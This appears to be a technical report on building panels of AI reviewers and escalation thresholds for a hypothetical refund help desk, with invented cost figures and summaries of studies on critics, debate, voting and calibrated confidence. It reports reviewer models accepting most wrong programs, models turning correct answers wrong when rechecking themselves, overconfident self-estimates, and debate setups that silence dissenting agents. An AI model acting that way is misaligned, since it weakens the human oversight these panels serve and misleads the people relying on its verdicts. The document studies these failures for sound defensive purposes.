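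A shared blind spot can account for the difference. Suppose 14.5% of the faults (290 a month) escape all three models, perhaps because they depend on a delivery date that none of the models has access to. For an overall miss rate of 30%, each model must also miss about 18% of the other 1,710 faults. If those misses are independent, all three models miss about ten of these faults a month, which brings the total missed by all three to 300. Any two of the models both miss 17.3% of all faults, so φ is about 0.40 and the panel has about 1.7 effective votes.

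A fourth model with the same blind spot would catch about eight of the 300 faults, and catching those eight would be worth at most $8,000. If it also raised false alarms as often as the other models, but on different replies, it would send about 4,000 more sound replies to humans each month, which would cost $16,000. A model that also missed 30% of faults, but independently of the panel, would catch 210 of the 300.

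When choosing between panels, the firm should count the faults that every model misses rather than rely on φ alone, because those are the only faults that get past the any-flag rule. Three models that each miss 30% of faults, with a correlation of 0.40 between every pair, could jointly miss as few as 92 faults or as many as 346. The number is low if each pair overlaps on different faults and high if all the pairs overlap on the same ones.

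The firm should count a panel's independent opinions on faulty replies only. Sound replies make up 98% of the total, so a correlation over all replies would mostly reflect false alarms. Overlap between false alarms saves the firm money, because three flags on one sound reply trigger only one human check.

### Choosing models by what the others miss

Replacing one or two of the most accurate models on a panel with less accurate ones can make the panel more accurate and its errors more varied. Li and colleagues tested panels of the five and seven most accurate models on four datasets, then looked at every panel they could make by replacing one or two members. In all eight cases, at least one new panel was both more accurate than the original and more varied in its errors. When they chose the most varied of the more accurate panels, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure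 of variety by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. In one case the new panel of five left out the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and included the least accurate, DeepSeek V3.2.

The gains in accuracy may be partly luck. They range from one to eleven items in 1,000, and Li and colleagues chose each winning panel from thousands, then scored it on the same items they had used to choose it. When they repeated the search on all the available sentence pairs and explanations, with six of the models replaced, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. The study shows that a strong model can be redundant, but it gives much weaker evidence that any particular swap will help on new items.

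The firm can run a similar search on its own faults. It needs several hundred faulty replies with reference labels, and a random sample of 1,000 replies contains only about 20. While people still read every reply, they find about 1,600 faults a month, and the firm can set aside 400 of these. It has to do this before the panel takes over, because people will then see only flagged replies, and faults collected from those will include none that the panel missed. The collection should also include faults that ordinary reviewers overlooked and the expert found, or it will leave out the kinds of fault that reviewers tend to miss.

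Each candidate model judges the 400 faulty replies and a few thousand sound ones. The firm starts with the model that catches the most faults at a tolerable rate of false alarms. It then adds the candidate that catches the most of the faults the first model missed, and repeats this until the next model's extra false alarms would outweigh the extra faults it catches.

Suppose the present panel misses 60 of the 400, the same 15% as before, and the firm is considering three additions.

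| Possible addition (all figures invented) | Faults caught alone, of 400 | Caught among the panel's 60 joint misses | False alarms added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with similar errors | 320 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Weaker model with different errors | 220 | 21 | 4,000 |
| Lookup of the delivery date | 60 | 24 | 100 |

Adding the strong model to the panel helps least, even though it is the best reviewer of the three. The weaker model catches five times as many of the errors that the existing reviewers all miss, but it also raises twice as many false alarms.

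The lookup is a short program, not a language model. The drafting model enters any refund it promises in a separate field, and the program compares the promise with the delivery date in the shop's database. It catches only late refunds, but at this rate it would stop about 120 of the 300 faults that now go out each month. Running software tests has the same advantage, because the result does not depend on whether a model finds the code convincing.

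The firm should read the faults that every candidate missed to find out where such a check would help. Manrique and colleagues did this with their ten hardest legal questions. Two concerned a resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Another model with the same training data and the same prompt would probably have failed those questions too. Manrique and colleagues therefore recommend using better individual models or giving models authoritative sources over taking a vote.

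Before relying on the new panel, the firm should test it on faults that were not used to choose it. If the panel misses 5% of the faults used to choose it and 9% of the others, the firm should plan for 180 missed faults a month rather than 100.

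## How models criticise and correct work

The firm needs a critic's written findings to repair a refund reply that a vote has held back, because the vote doesn't show what to change. The firm must also decide which models see the findings, which model acts on them and who checks the result.

### Four protocols

Several critics can work from the same material as the panel's voters without seeing one another's findings. Each returns a list of faults, quoting the sentence at fault and the rule it breaks in each case. A program can merge the lists by keeping every finding, as in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), or a further model can write one critique from them all. The same paper cites 2025 work by Zeng and others in which a merging model raised F1 by up to 43.67% on 1,000 code changes. F1 combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of faults found. A merging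 model can remove duplicates and false alarms, but it can also drop the only correct finding, so the firm should keep the separate lists.

In critique and revision, a critic reports its findings and a reviser uses them to write a new version. A checker then compares the two versions and either passes the new one or lists the faults that remain.

The critic may be wrong, so another model can criticise the critique. That model receives the draft and, usually, two critiques of it. It returns its own verdict on the draft, with reasons for accepting or rejecting the critics' findings.

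In a debate, one model argues that the reply is sound and another argues that it is faulty. Each answers the other's argument. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

| Protocol | A small version | Model calls, not counting the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Independent critiques, merged | Three critics, one merging model | 4 (3 if a program merges) |
| Critique, revision, second check | One critic, one reviser, one checker | 3, plus 2 for each further round |
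| Critique of the critique | Two critics, one model that judges their critiques | 3 |
| Debate before a judge | Two debaters, two rounds, one judge | 5 (4 if the judge is a person) |

The number of calls understates the cost of a long exchange, because each later call must also process what the earlier ones produced.

### The refund reply, criticised and revised

The critic quotes the promised refund, cites the 14-day limit for opened goods and points to the customer's mention of 20 days. It marks the fault as serious but does not rewrite anything.

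The reviser receives the critique along with the message, the draft and the rules. Its new version apologises, refuses the refund and explains that the shop accepts no returns after 14 days. If the shop actually takes unopened goods back for 30 days, the revision has fixed one fault but introduced a false statement about the returns policy.

The checker receives both versions, the critique and the rules. It must check whether the named fault is gone and whether every changed sentence agrees with the rules. Here it confirms that the refund promise is gone, but quotes the new sentence about returns as a fault. The reviser limits that sentence to opened goods, and the second check passes. The repair takes five calls, whereas a checker that looked only for the original fault would have approved the first revision after three.

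Revision is riskier when the draft was right. Suppose another customer wants to return headphones after 20 days because one earpiece is dead, and the shop allows more time to return defective goods. If the draft correctly promised a refund, a critic that only counted days would flag it, and the reviser would change it to a wrongful refusal. Suppose models revised, without a human, every reply that the firm's panel flags in a month, and repaired 80% of the 1,700 faulty ones, or 1,360. They would do as much harm as good if they also introduced a serious fault into just over 10% of the 13,300 sound ones.

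A model that rechecks its own answer without new information can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) asked a model to verify its work after it had correctly matched a set of invoices to a company's expenses. It changed to a wrong answer in three of five trials. Five trials are very few, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a larger body of work by Jie Huang and others (2024), which found that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

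### CriticGPT's real and imaginary bugs

To train a critic, developers need to know which critiques are right, and people who overlook a fault cannot reward a model for finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI addressed this problem by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors could test their bugs on an existing critic, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors described each bug, then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what the critiques should have found. The researchers used reinforcement learning on these rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

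Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to what the reviewers didn't know and the difficulty of the bugs.

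CriticGPT's critiques of errors that ChatGPT had made by itself are usually reported as preferred 63% of the time, but the two original accounts disagree about what they were compared with. The paper's abstract compares them with human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT compares them with ChatGPT's. If the announcement is right, the figure measures what the training added and doesn't compare CriticGPT with people. The results on inserted bugs don't show how critics and people compare on ordinary errors, because those bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot.

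CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques reported more bugs, both real and imaginary. To control the balance between the two, the researchers made the model quote a passage and comment on it, sampled four continuations, kept the best two and repeated the process. This produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer, so one final critique could require 28 samples. A program then chose the candidate with the highest sum of predicted quality and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led it to choose longer critiques.

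Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They still reported more imaginary bugs than unaided contractors did, so a false critique could mislead its reader.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave answers rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, its critiques may have influenced the people who read them, or both. The experiment does not separate these effects.

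### Why a critic may leave suspicions out

Trębacz and colleagues built their reviewer into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. The same model can follow instructions to report every possible issue or only the most certain and critical ones. A wrong comment can take as long to dismiss as a right one takes to confirm. In a talk on the project, Trębacz recalled that she had sometimes thought a comment on her old code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

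The team's formula, given in the first section, implies a minimum probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

$$p > \frac{V + D}{S + D}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct finding saves a programmer $200, checking a finding costs $50, and a wrong finding does another $50 of damage. The critic should then report only findings that are at least 40% likely to be right. At the invented help desk, a check costs $4 and flagging a real fault saves about $800 on average, allowing for the human's misses. Ignoring any further damage from false alarms, the critic there should report even a suspicion that is only 0.5% likely to be right.

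Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for changes written by people. These figures measure whether people found the comments useful. They don't show how many bugs the reviewer left unmentioned out of caution. Better information can make a reviewer more accurate. When Trębacz and colleagues let a model read the whole code repository and run programs, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

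### Self-review or another model

The same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex, so the reviewer may repeat the writer's mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model would find more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 Korean-language items, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Claude reviewed the items in the session where it had produced them, and again in fresh sessions where it saw only the finished item. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

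Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, with the same number of calls. But on the 145 errors where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

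The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on programs (40.7% to 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% to 24.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored below Claude overall, so switching to another developer's model did not help when that model was weaker. These results are tentative. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. A program also matched the findings to the planted errors, and it could credit a comment that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason.

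*Gym-Anything* (2026) gives an example of what a second model can add. An AI agent built five practice tasks for a data-analysis program, three of which wrongly stated that the data was already loaded. The agent's own model and another model both caught this error. The other model also found a wrong file location, two incompatible software versions and a dependence on an unofficial download.

A second model was much less useful in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Ten models reviewed 2,180 programs, which came in pairs of one correct and one wrong program written by the same model for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. Three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. The reviewers told the programs in a pair apart only 4% to 19% of the time. The wrong programs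 were based on false assumptions, and the reviewers may not have had the facts that would expose them. At the help desk, a second critic without the order history has the same difficulty as the first.

### Criticising the critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one. If so, people could read critiques of critiques to supervise work that is too hard for them to judge directly. In the paper's protocol, a critic compares two worked answers to a question and gives a judgment and an answer. A second-order critic reads both answers and two such critiques. Including the original answers, a critique takes about as much effort as three answers, a second-order critique five, and a third-order critique seven.

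The first test of this involved 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, people were right 66.3% of the time answering alone, 82.5% as critics and 90.6% as second-order critics. But a second-order critic draws on the work of four other people. A majority vote of five separate answers was right 81.8% of the time, so at equal effort the critiques added about nine percentage points. On the other four sets, where one question is worth about 1.6 points, they added between 1.6 and 5.1 points.

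The researchers then gave people harder questions, along with answers and critiques written by AI. On difficult mathematics, people alone were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5-72B, the larger of the two models used. People who saw two of its answers reached 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques reached 70.3%, so people could improve on the work of a model that outperformed them. Further layers of critique did not reliably help, and a third-order critique lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

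Most of the AI models gained little or nothing from criticising their own answers. Wen and colleagues tested two small ones, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each answered correctly in some runs but fewer than 70%. Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen as a critic was right 55.5% of the time. Given two wrong answers, Qwen was right 1.1% of the time and Gemma 13.6%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows what can happen when critics miss the same error. If two critics both overlook the 14-day rule, a third that mainly compares their critiques is unlikely to mention it. The third critic should check the draft against the rules before reading their critiques.

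### Debate compared with a vote

Evidence for debate before a judge is mixed. Wen and colleagues report that groups led by Akbir Khan and Julian Michael had promising results with questions about stories, whereas Kenton and others found limited benefits on a broader range of reasoning tasks. McAleese and colleagues point out that judges in the story experiments had not read the stories, so the debaters could tell them something new. A judge at the help desk can read the 14-day rule directly and has less to learn from an argument about it.

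Many experiments called debates have no judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. This uses more compute than a single answer, so for a fair comparison it should be tested against a vote that uses the same amount of compute but in which the models don't read one another's answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with majority voting, using small models. Three agents debating for three rounds were 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than a single answer on three sets of questions. But debate had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers from one model. The debates took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, because the agents had to reread one another's arguments each round. *Debate or Vote* (2025) also attributes most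 of debate's apparent gain to voting. In its tests, voting alone raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. However, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes a study that reached the opposite result when each agent had its own context instead of a shared one.

Discussion did correct errors in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. A majority vote without discussion would have corrected none of them. But the invented firm's any-flag rule already sends a minority's objection to a human. Debate could help the firm only by removing some of the 13,300 false alarms, and it may also remove correct flags.

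### Pipelines that gather evidence first

Critics can also work from evidence that programs have prepared for them. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, needed this because they had invited the public to prove ten formulas in number theory and received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. Their pipeline has four steps:

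1. Programs run the submitted code and record whether it works and whether any formal proof takes a step for granted.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so an error in the proof can't colour the reading of the code.
3. A further agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts between them.
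4. A judge, human or AI, reads the results and grades the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

Sorani and colleagues had three models grade the submissions with and without this preparation, under the same spending limits. With it, the models' agreement with human verdicts on code rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. The first figure is no better than grading everything "partial" would achieve. Code wrongly graded as correct fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of all verdicts.

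On written proofs, the models became stricter but not more accurate. Wrong acceptances fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all 411 verdicts, a drop of about nine. Among the 162 verdicts on correct proofs, the share that marked the proof down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%, an increase of about twelve verdicts. Overall agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3%.

The human graders had also read AI summaries, except when they graded formal proofs in the language Lean, so the reference labels may have favoured the pipeline on code. Only one person graded each part of a submission. The researchers also did not remove the steps one at a time, so nobody knows whether the improvement on code came from running the programs, separating the summaries or comparing them.

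Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a pipeline that their company, Isotopes AI, sells for financial analysis. A planner sets the acceptance criteria before work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents do the work, and critics running on models from different providers can each veto the result and send it back. Of 522 user sessions, 130 passed the critics at the first attempt and 351 passed after one or more retries. Users rejected the remaining 41, so the company reports a success rate of 92.1%.

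That rate counts any result the user accepted as a success, even if it had a fault that neither the critics nor the user noticed. The company also treats all 392 sessions that critics sent back as containing real errors, though it did not measure how often its critics were wrong. A small test on an invoice task is more informative because the correct answer was known, so an unnoticed fault could not count as a success. The full system was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single model in 6 of 10, though the test covered only that one task.

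### When to stop and which version to keep

Two rounds of revision are a sensible limit for the help desk. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, most repairs came in the first exchange. When Song had Claude review its work a second time in the same session, F1 fell from 27.1% to 21.7% because Claude found fewer real errors and more of its findings matched no real error. Later rounds can also be expensive. At Isotopes AI, the 109 sessions that needed six or more extra attempts accounted for 68% of all spending on retries.

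The invented firm should stop revising early mainly because each rewrite can introduce a new fault. Cost matters less, at about a cent per call. The firm should stop at once and send the reply to a human if the critic repeats an objection that the reviser has already tried to address, or if the answer depends on information neither model has, such as a delivery date.

A revision should replace the original only after a checker that wrote neither version confirms that the fault was real, that the revision removes it and that the changed sentences are correct. The checker should see the two versions in random order, with nothing to show which is newer. If the fault was real but the revision is no better, neither version should go out. Both should go to a human with the critique, so that the human can repair the original without first undoing the model's changes.

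Discussion can also remove a correct objection. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) warns that debating models can settle on a wrong answer under social pressure. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a system that switches off agents that disagree with the emerging consensus. This may be efficient for problem-solving, but in a review pipeline it could switch off the only model that detected the 14-day limit.

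The firm should therefore record each model's verdict and reasons before any model sees another's. If a model later withdraws a flag, the reply should still go to a human unless the model cites a rule or an order record that disproves its objection. A program can check that the citation exists. Isotopes AI likewise sends conflicts between critics to a person, though none arose in its 522 sessions because each critic checked a different aspect of the work. The firm's three models all judge the same reply, so they will disagree often. The human who decides should see the dissenting critique in its original words.

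## Setting the confidence threshold for calling a human

The invented firm sends a reply to a human when at least one of its three models flags it, and releases every other reply, however low the models' confidence. If the models also gave confidence scores, people could check the low-confidence passes too. The firm would have to decide how low a score justifies a $4 check, find a confidence measure it can trust, and test the threshold and the measure together on labelled replies.

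### What a human check is worth

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the confidence threshold from two costs. Suppose a model's verdict is right with probability *p*. Acting on the verdict costs nothing if it is right and $c_{error}$ if it is wrong, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{error}$. Asking a human costs $c_{review}$ either way. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

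$$p < 1 - \frac{c_{review}}{c_{error}}$$

For the invented firm, a human check costs $4 and a missed fault costs $1,000, so the threshold is 99.6%. A human should read any reply that is less likely than that to be sound.

This derivation assumes that the human is always right. If she catches only a share *h* of the faults, escalation costs $c_{review}$ plus the damage from the faults she misses, which is $(1-h)(1-p)\,c_{error}$ on average. Escalation is then cheaper when

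$$p < 1 - \frac{c_{review}}{h \times c_{error}}$$

The firm's reviewers catch only 80% of faults, so each check prevents less damage and the threshold falls to 1 − 4/800, or 0.995. If a reviewer cannot see a fault at all, *h* is zero and no amount of doubt justifies paying her to look. This is true of late refunds if her screen does not show the delivery date, so those replies should go to someone who can see it.

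In the next table, the firm divides the replies that all three models passed into doubtful and confident ones. The numbers in each group are invented, like the firm's other figures.

| Replies | Number | Faults | Share faulty | Cost of reading them all | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one model | 15,000 | 1,700 | 11.3% | $60,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Passed by all three, with some doubt | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
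| Passed by all three, confidently | 75,000 | 200 | 0.27% | $300,000 | $160,000 |

On average, 0.35% of the passed replies are faulty, which is below the 0.5% at which a check pays for itself. Reading all 85,000 would therefore lose money, but reading only the 10,000 doubtful ones would gain $40,000 a month. A group of replies can need human review even when the average fault rate looks acceptable.

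### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. If it must answer "sound" or "faulty", the probabilities of those two words can serve as its confidence, at no extra cost. But many developers do not let customers see these probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), the Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro.

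The firm can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the scale is coarse and models tend to choose round numbers. If the model answers in whole numbers, only 100 meets the firm's threshold of 99.5.

Repeated sampling asks a model the same question several times and counts how often its verdicts agree. Exact repetition may reveal little, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests but changed four of 48 when the researchers reworded the instructions. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) therefore vary the prompt. They show the model a few verdicts by one human annotator, ask for its own verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. The model's confidence is the average probability across these "simulated annotators".

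Jung and colleagues compared these signals on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better one. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is best. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo: calibration error | GPT-4 Turbo: ranking | Mistral 7B: calibration error | Mistral 7B: ranking |
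|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.64 | 0.374 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.55 | 0.414 | 0.49 |
| Five simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.63 |

Simulated annotators did best on both measures, but most of the gain on this dataset came from varying the prompt and averaging the results rather than from imitating particular people. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo examples with random labels, its calibration error was still only 0.113 and its ranking score 0.71. Simulating more annotators also requires more calls. In a later test on chatbot conversations, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% and made the review more than four times as expensive.

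Stated confidence may work better with newer models. Hsiao warned judge models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. On a test of factual accuracy, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Models that Hsiao dates to after the start of 2025 kept their accuracy under these instructions, while older models lost some. Among GPT models, the newer ones' stated confidence also held up better than label probabilities on subjective tasks. But Hsiao could compare the two signals in only four models, all from one company, and measured how well the scores followed human ratings rather than how many errors a threshold would catch. A firm should test both signals on its own replies and repeat the test when it changes models.

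Disagreement among the panel's models is a fourth signal, and the firm already pays for it. In the earlier breakdown, about 140 of the 1,700 flagged faults were flagged by only one model. If 12,000 of the 13,300 false alarms also had a single flag, about 1.1% of the single-flag replies would be faulty. A human check of such a reply would prevent about $9 of damage on average and cost $4, so it would be worth checking replies that only one model flags.

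Agreement between models is harder to interpret. If sound and faulty replies were equally common, and three independent models each gave a reply a 90% chance of being sound, multiplying their odds would give a combined probability of 99.9%. But the firm's three models provide only about 1.7 effective votes, so the same calculation would greatly overstate the probability that the reply is sound.

### Models asked to decide for themselves

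The firm could skip these calculations and let each model decide when to call a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that decision. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that kind. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

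The last column below uses the cost rule in reverse to give the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 or 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

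A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The invented firm's ratio is 200, after allowing for the faults its reviewers miss. None of these models would suit it, because six would release far too much and the other two would send most of the work to people. Size and developer did not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano differ by 38 points.

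Some models made better choices when told the costs of errors and reviews. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 64.7% of the time without the costs, 75.8% with them, and 87.1% when it was also allowed more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason, from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it made almost no mistakes, as long as the case stated how accurate the prediction was. When the case didn't, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the calculation.

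A short program can do the same arithmetic without any training. Estimating *p* is the hard part, and most of the models did it poorly. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case were up to 38 points too low and up to 27 points too high.

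Much smaller errors matter at the invented firm. If the panel's confidence is one percentage point too high, a threshold of 0.995 releases replies that are only 98.5% likely to be sound. A human check of such a reply costs $4 and prevents $12 of damage on average. *JEV-as-a-Judge* gives an idea of how precise such confidence figures are. The researchers asked Jev whether A was the right verdict and, separately, whether B was. The two probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.045 on average, nine times the 0.005 gap between the firm's threshold and certainty.

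The firm should use a model's confidence to sort replies into groups, then estimate each group's fault rate from labelled replies. The labelled replies must contain the same proportion of faults as ordinary work. Suppose the firm tests its panel on a set in which half the replies are faulty, and the panel passes 15% of the faulty replies and 86% of the sound ones. About 15% of the replies it passes are then faulty. In ordinary work, where 2% of replies are faulty, only about 0.35% of those it passes would be. If the firm used the test figure, it would send every reply to a human.

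Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, found a similar error in software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each paragraph of a case, and a formula combined the scores. The formula used a starting probability of 89.8%, the share of training cases in which the court had found a violation. Only half the cases in the test sample were violations, and the formula's calibration error was 0.46. Claude's estimate for the whole case had an error of 0.16, as did an average of the same paragraph scores.

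Saka then recalibrated the software, removed one of its formulas and set separate error limits for the two outcomes. On the full set of 1,000 cases, the share that the software decided wrongly and released without review fell from 3.8% to 0.5%, and 96.8% of the decisions it released were correct. These figures imply that the software settled only about one case in six and left the rest to lawyers.

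### Choosing a threshold from labelled verdicts

Jung and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a stated target. In one test, AI judges chose the better of two summaries, and the target was to agree with the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect 500 pairs that people have already judged, and record the AI judge's verdict and confidence on each.
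2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the verdicts above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 10% of the time. This upper bound comes from the exact binomial distribution.
4. If the bound is 10% or less, lower the threshold slightly and repeat the calculation.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed.

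Suppose 100 verdicts are above the threshold. If five are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9.1% and the threshold passes. If six are wrong, the bound is about 10.3% and the threshold fails, although the measured error rate is only 6%. The test needs this allowance because a judge with a true error rate above 10% could make few errors on these 100 pairs by chance. The fixed order also protects against chance, because researchers who tried every threshold and kept the most favourable one would often choose one that had passed by luck.

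The procedure also works for a cascade of models. Mistral 7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 judged those on which Mistral was unsure, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the rest. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the cascade settled 55.7% of the pairs on average and met the target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of runs. When the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo alone and accepted any threshold with a measured error rate below 10%, it settled 57.7% of the pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. When they treated its stated probabilities as accurate, it settled 89.6% of the pairs and met the target in 42.0% of runs.

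The pairs that the models leave unsettled may also be hard for people. In a test on chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs that the cascade settled. One reviewer's verdict on an escalated pair is therefore less reliable than their average accuracy suggests.

A looser guarantee lets the models settle more items. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also chooses a threshold from labelled pairs, but guarantees only that the error rate will stay below the target on average over many calibration sets. For a 10% target, its rule subtracts 0.1 for each correct verdict above the threshold and adds 0.9 for each wrong one, then picks the lowest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With 100 verdicts above the threshold, this permits nine errors, while Jung and colleagues permit five. In tests on three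 sets of chatbot answers, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods that met the same limit.

An average that close to 10% means some calibration sets produced thresholds with error rates above 10%. This may be acceptable for a researcher who runs hundreds of evaluations. The invented firm sets its threshold once and uses it for months, so it needs a guarantee that is likely to hold for its own calibration set.

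Badshah and colleagues also improve the confidence measure. Models often favour whichever answer they read first, so the judge sees each pair in both orders and the two probabilities are averaged. A judge that gives answer A a probability of 95% when A comes first and 25% when it comes second averages 60%, which is low enough to escalate. The help desk judges one reply at a time, so it cannot swap the order, but it could vary the wording of the question.

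The procedure in *Trust or Escalate* works best when higher confidence always means fewer errors. If a few errors have the highest confidence, the strictest threshold fails and the search stops before it reaches looser ones that would have passed. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that higher confidence sometimes came with more errors when GPT-4 was the judge, whether they measured confidence with label probabilities or simulated annotators. They therefore train a small neural network to produce a better confidence score from the probabilities that the judge gives under different sets of examples. During training, the network compares a verdict that matched the human choice with one that did not, and is penalized unless it scores the matching verdict higher by a certain margin. The training also adjusts this margin, because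 a wider one separates the verdicts more clearly but is harder to achieve.

With this score, the thresholds met their agreement targets more often. The theoretical guarantee covers only how often the network ranks a wrong verdict above a right one, so the firm would still need to test the threshold. Scoring each new item also takes many calls to the judge. If the researchers used every combination of three examples from each of three annotators, each item would take 21 calls.

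### Do cascades improve accuracy or only save money?

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a cascade in which Jev judges first and GPT-6, a much more expensive model that reasons before answering, takes the doubtful cases. The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs of answers, then tested it on 1,610 others. Jev escalated 31% of them, and these contained 85% of its errors. The cascade was right 93.4% of the time, 0.9 percentage points above GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because Jev was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

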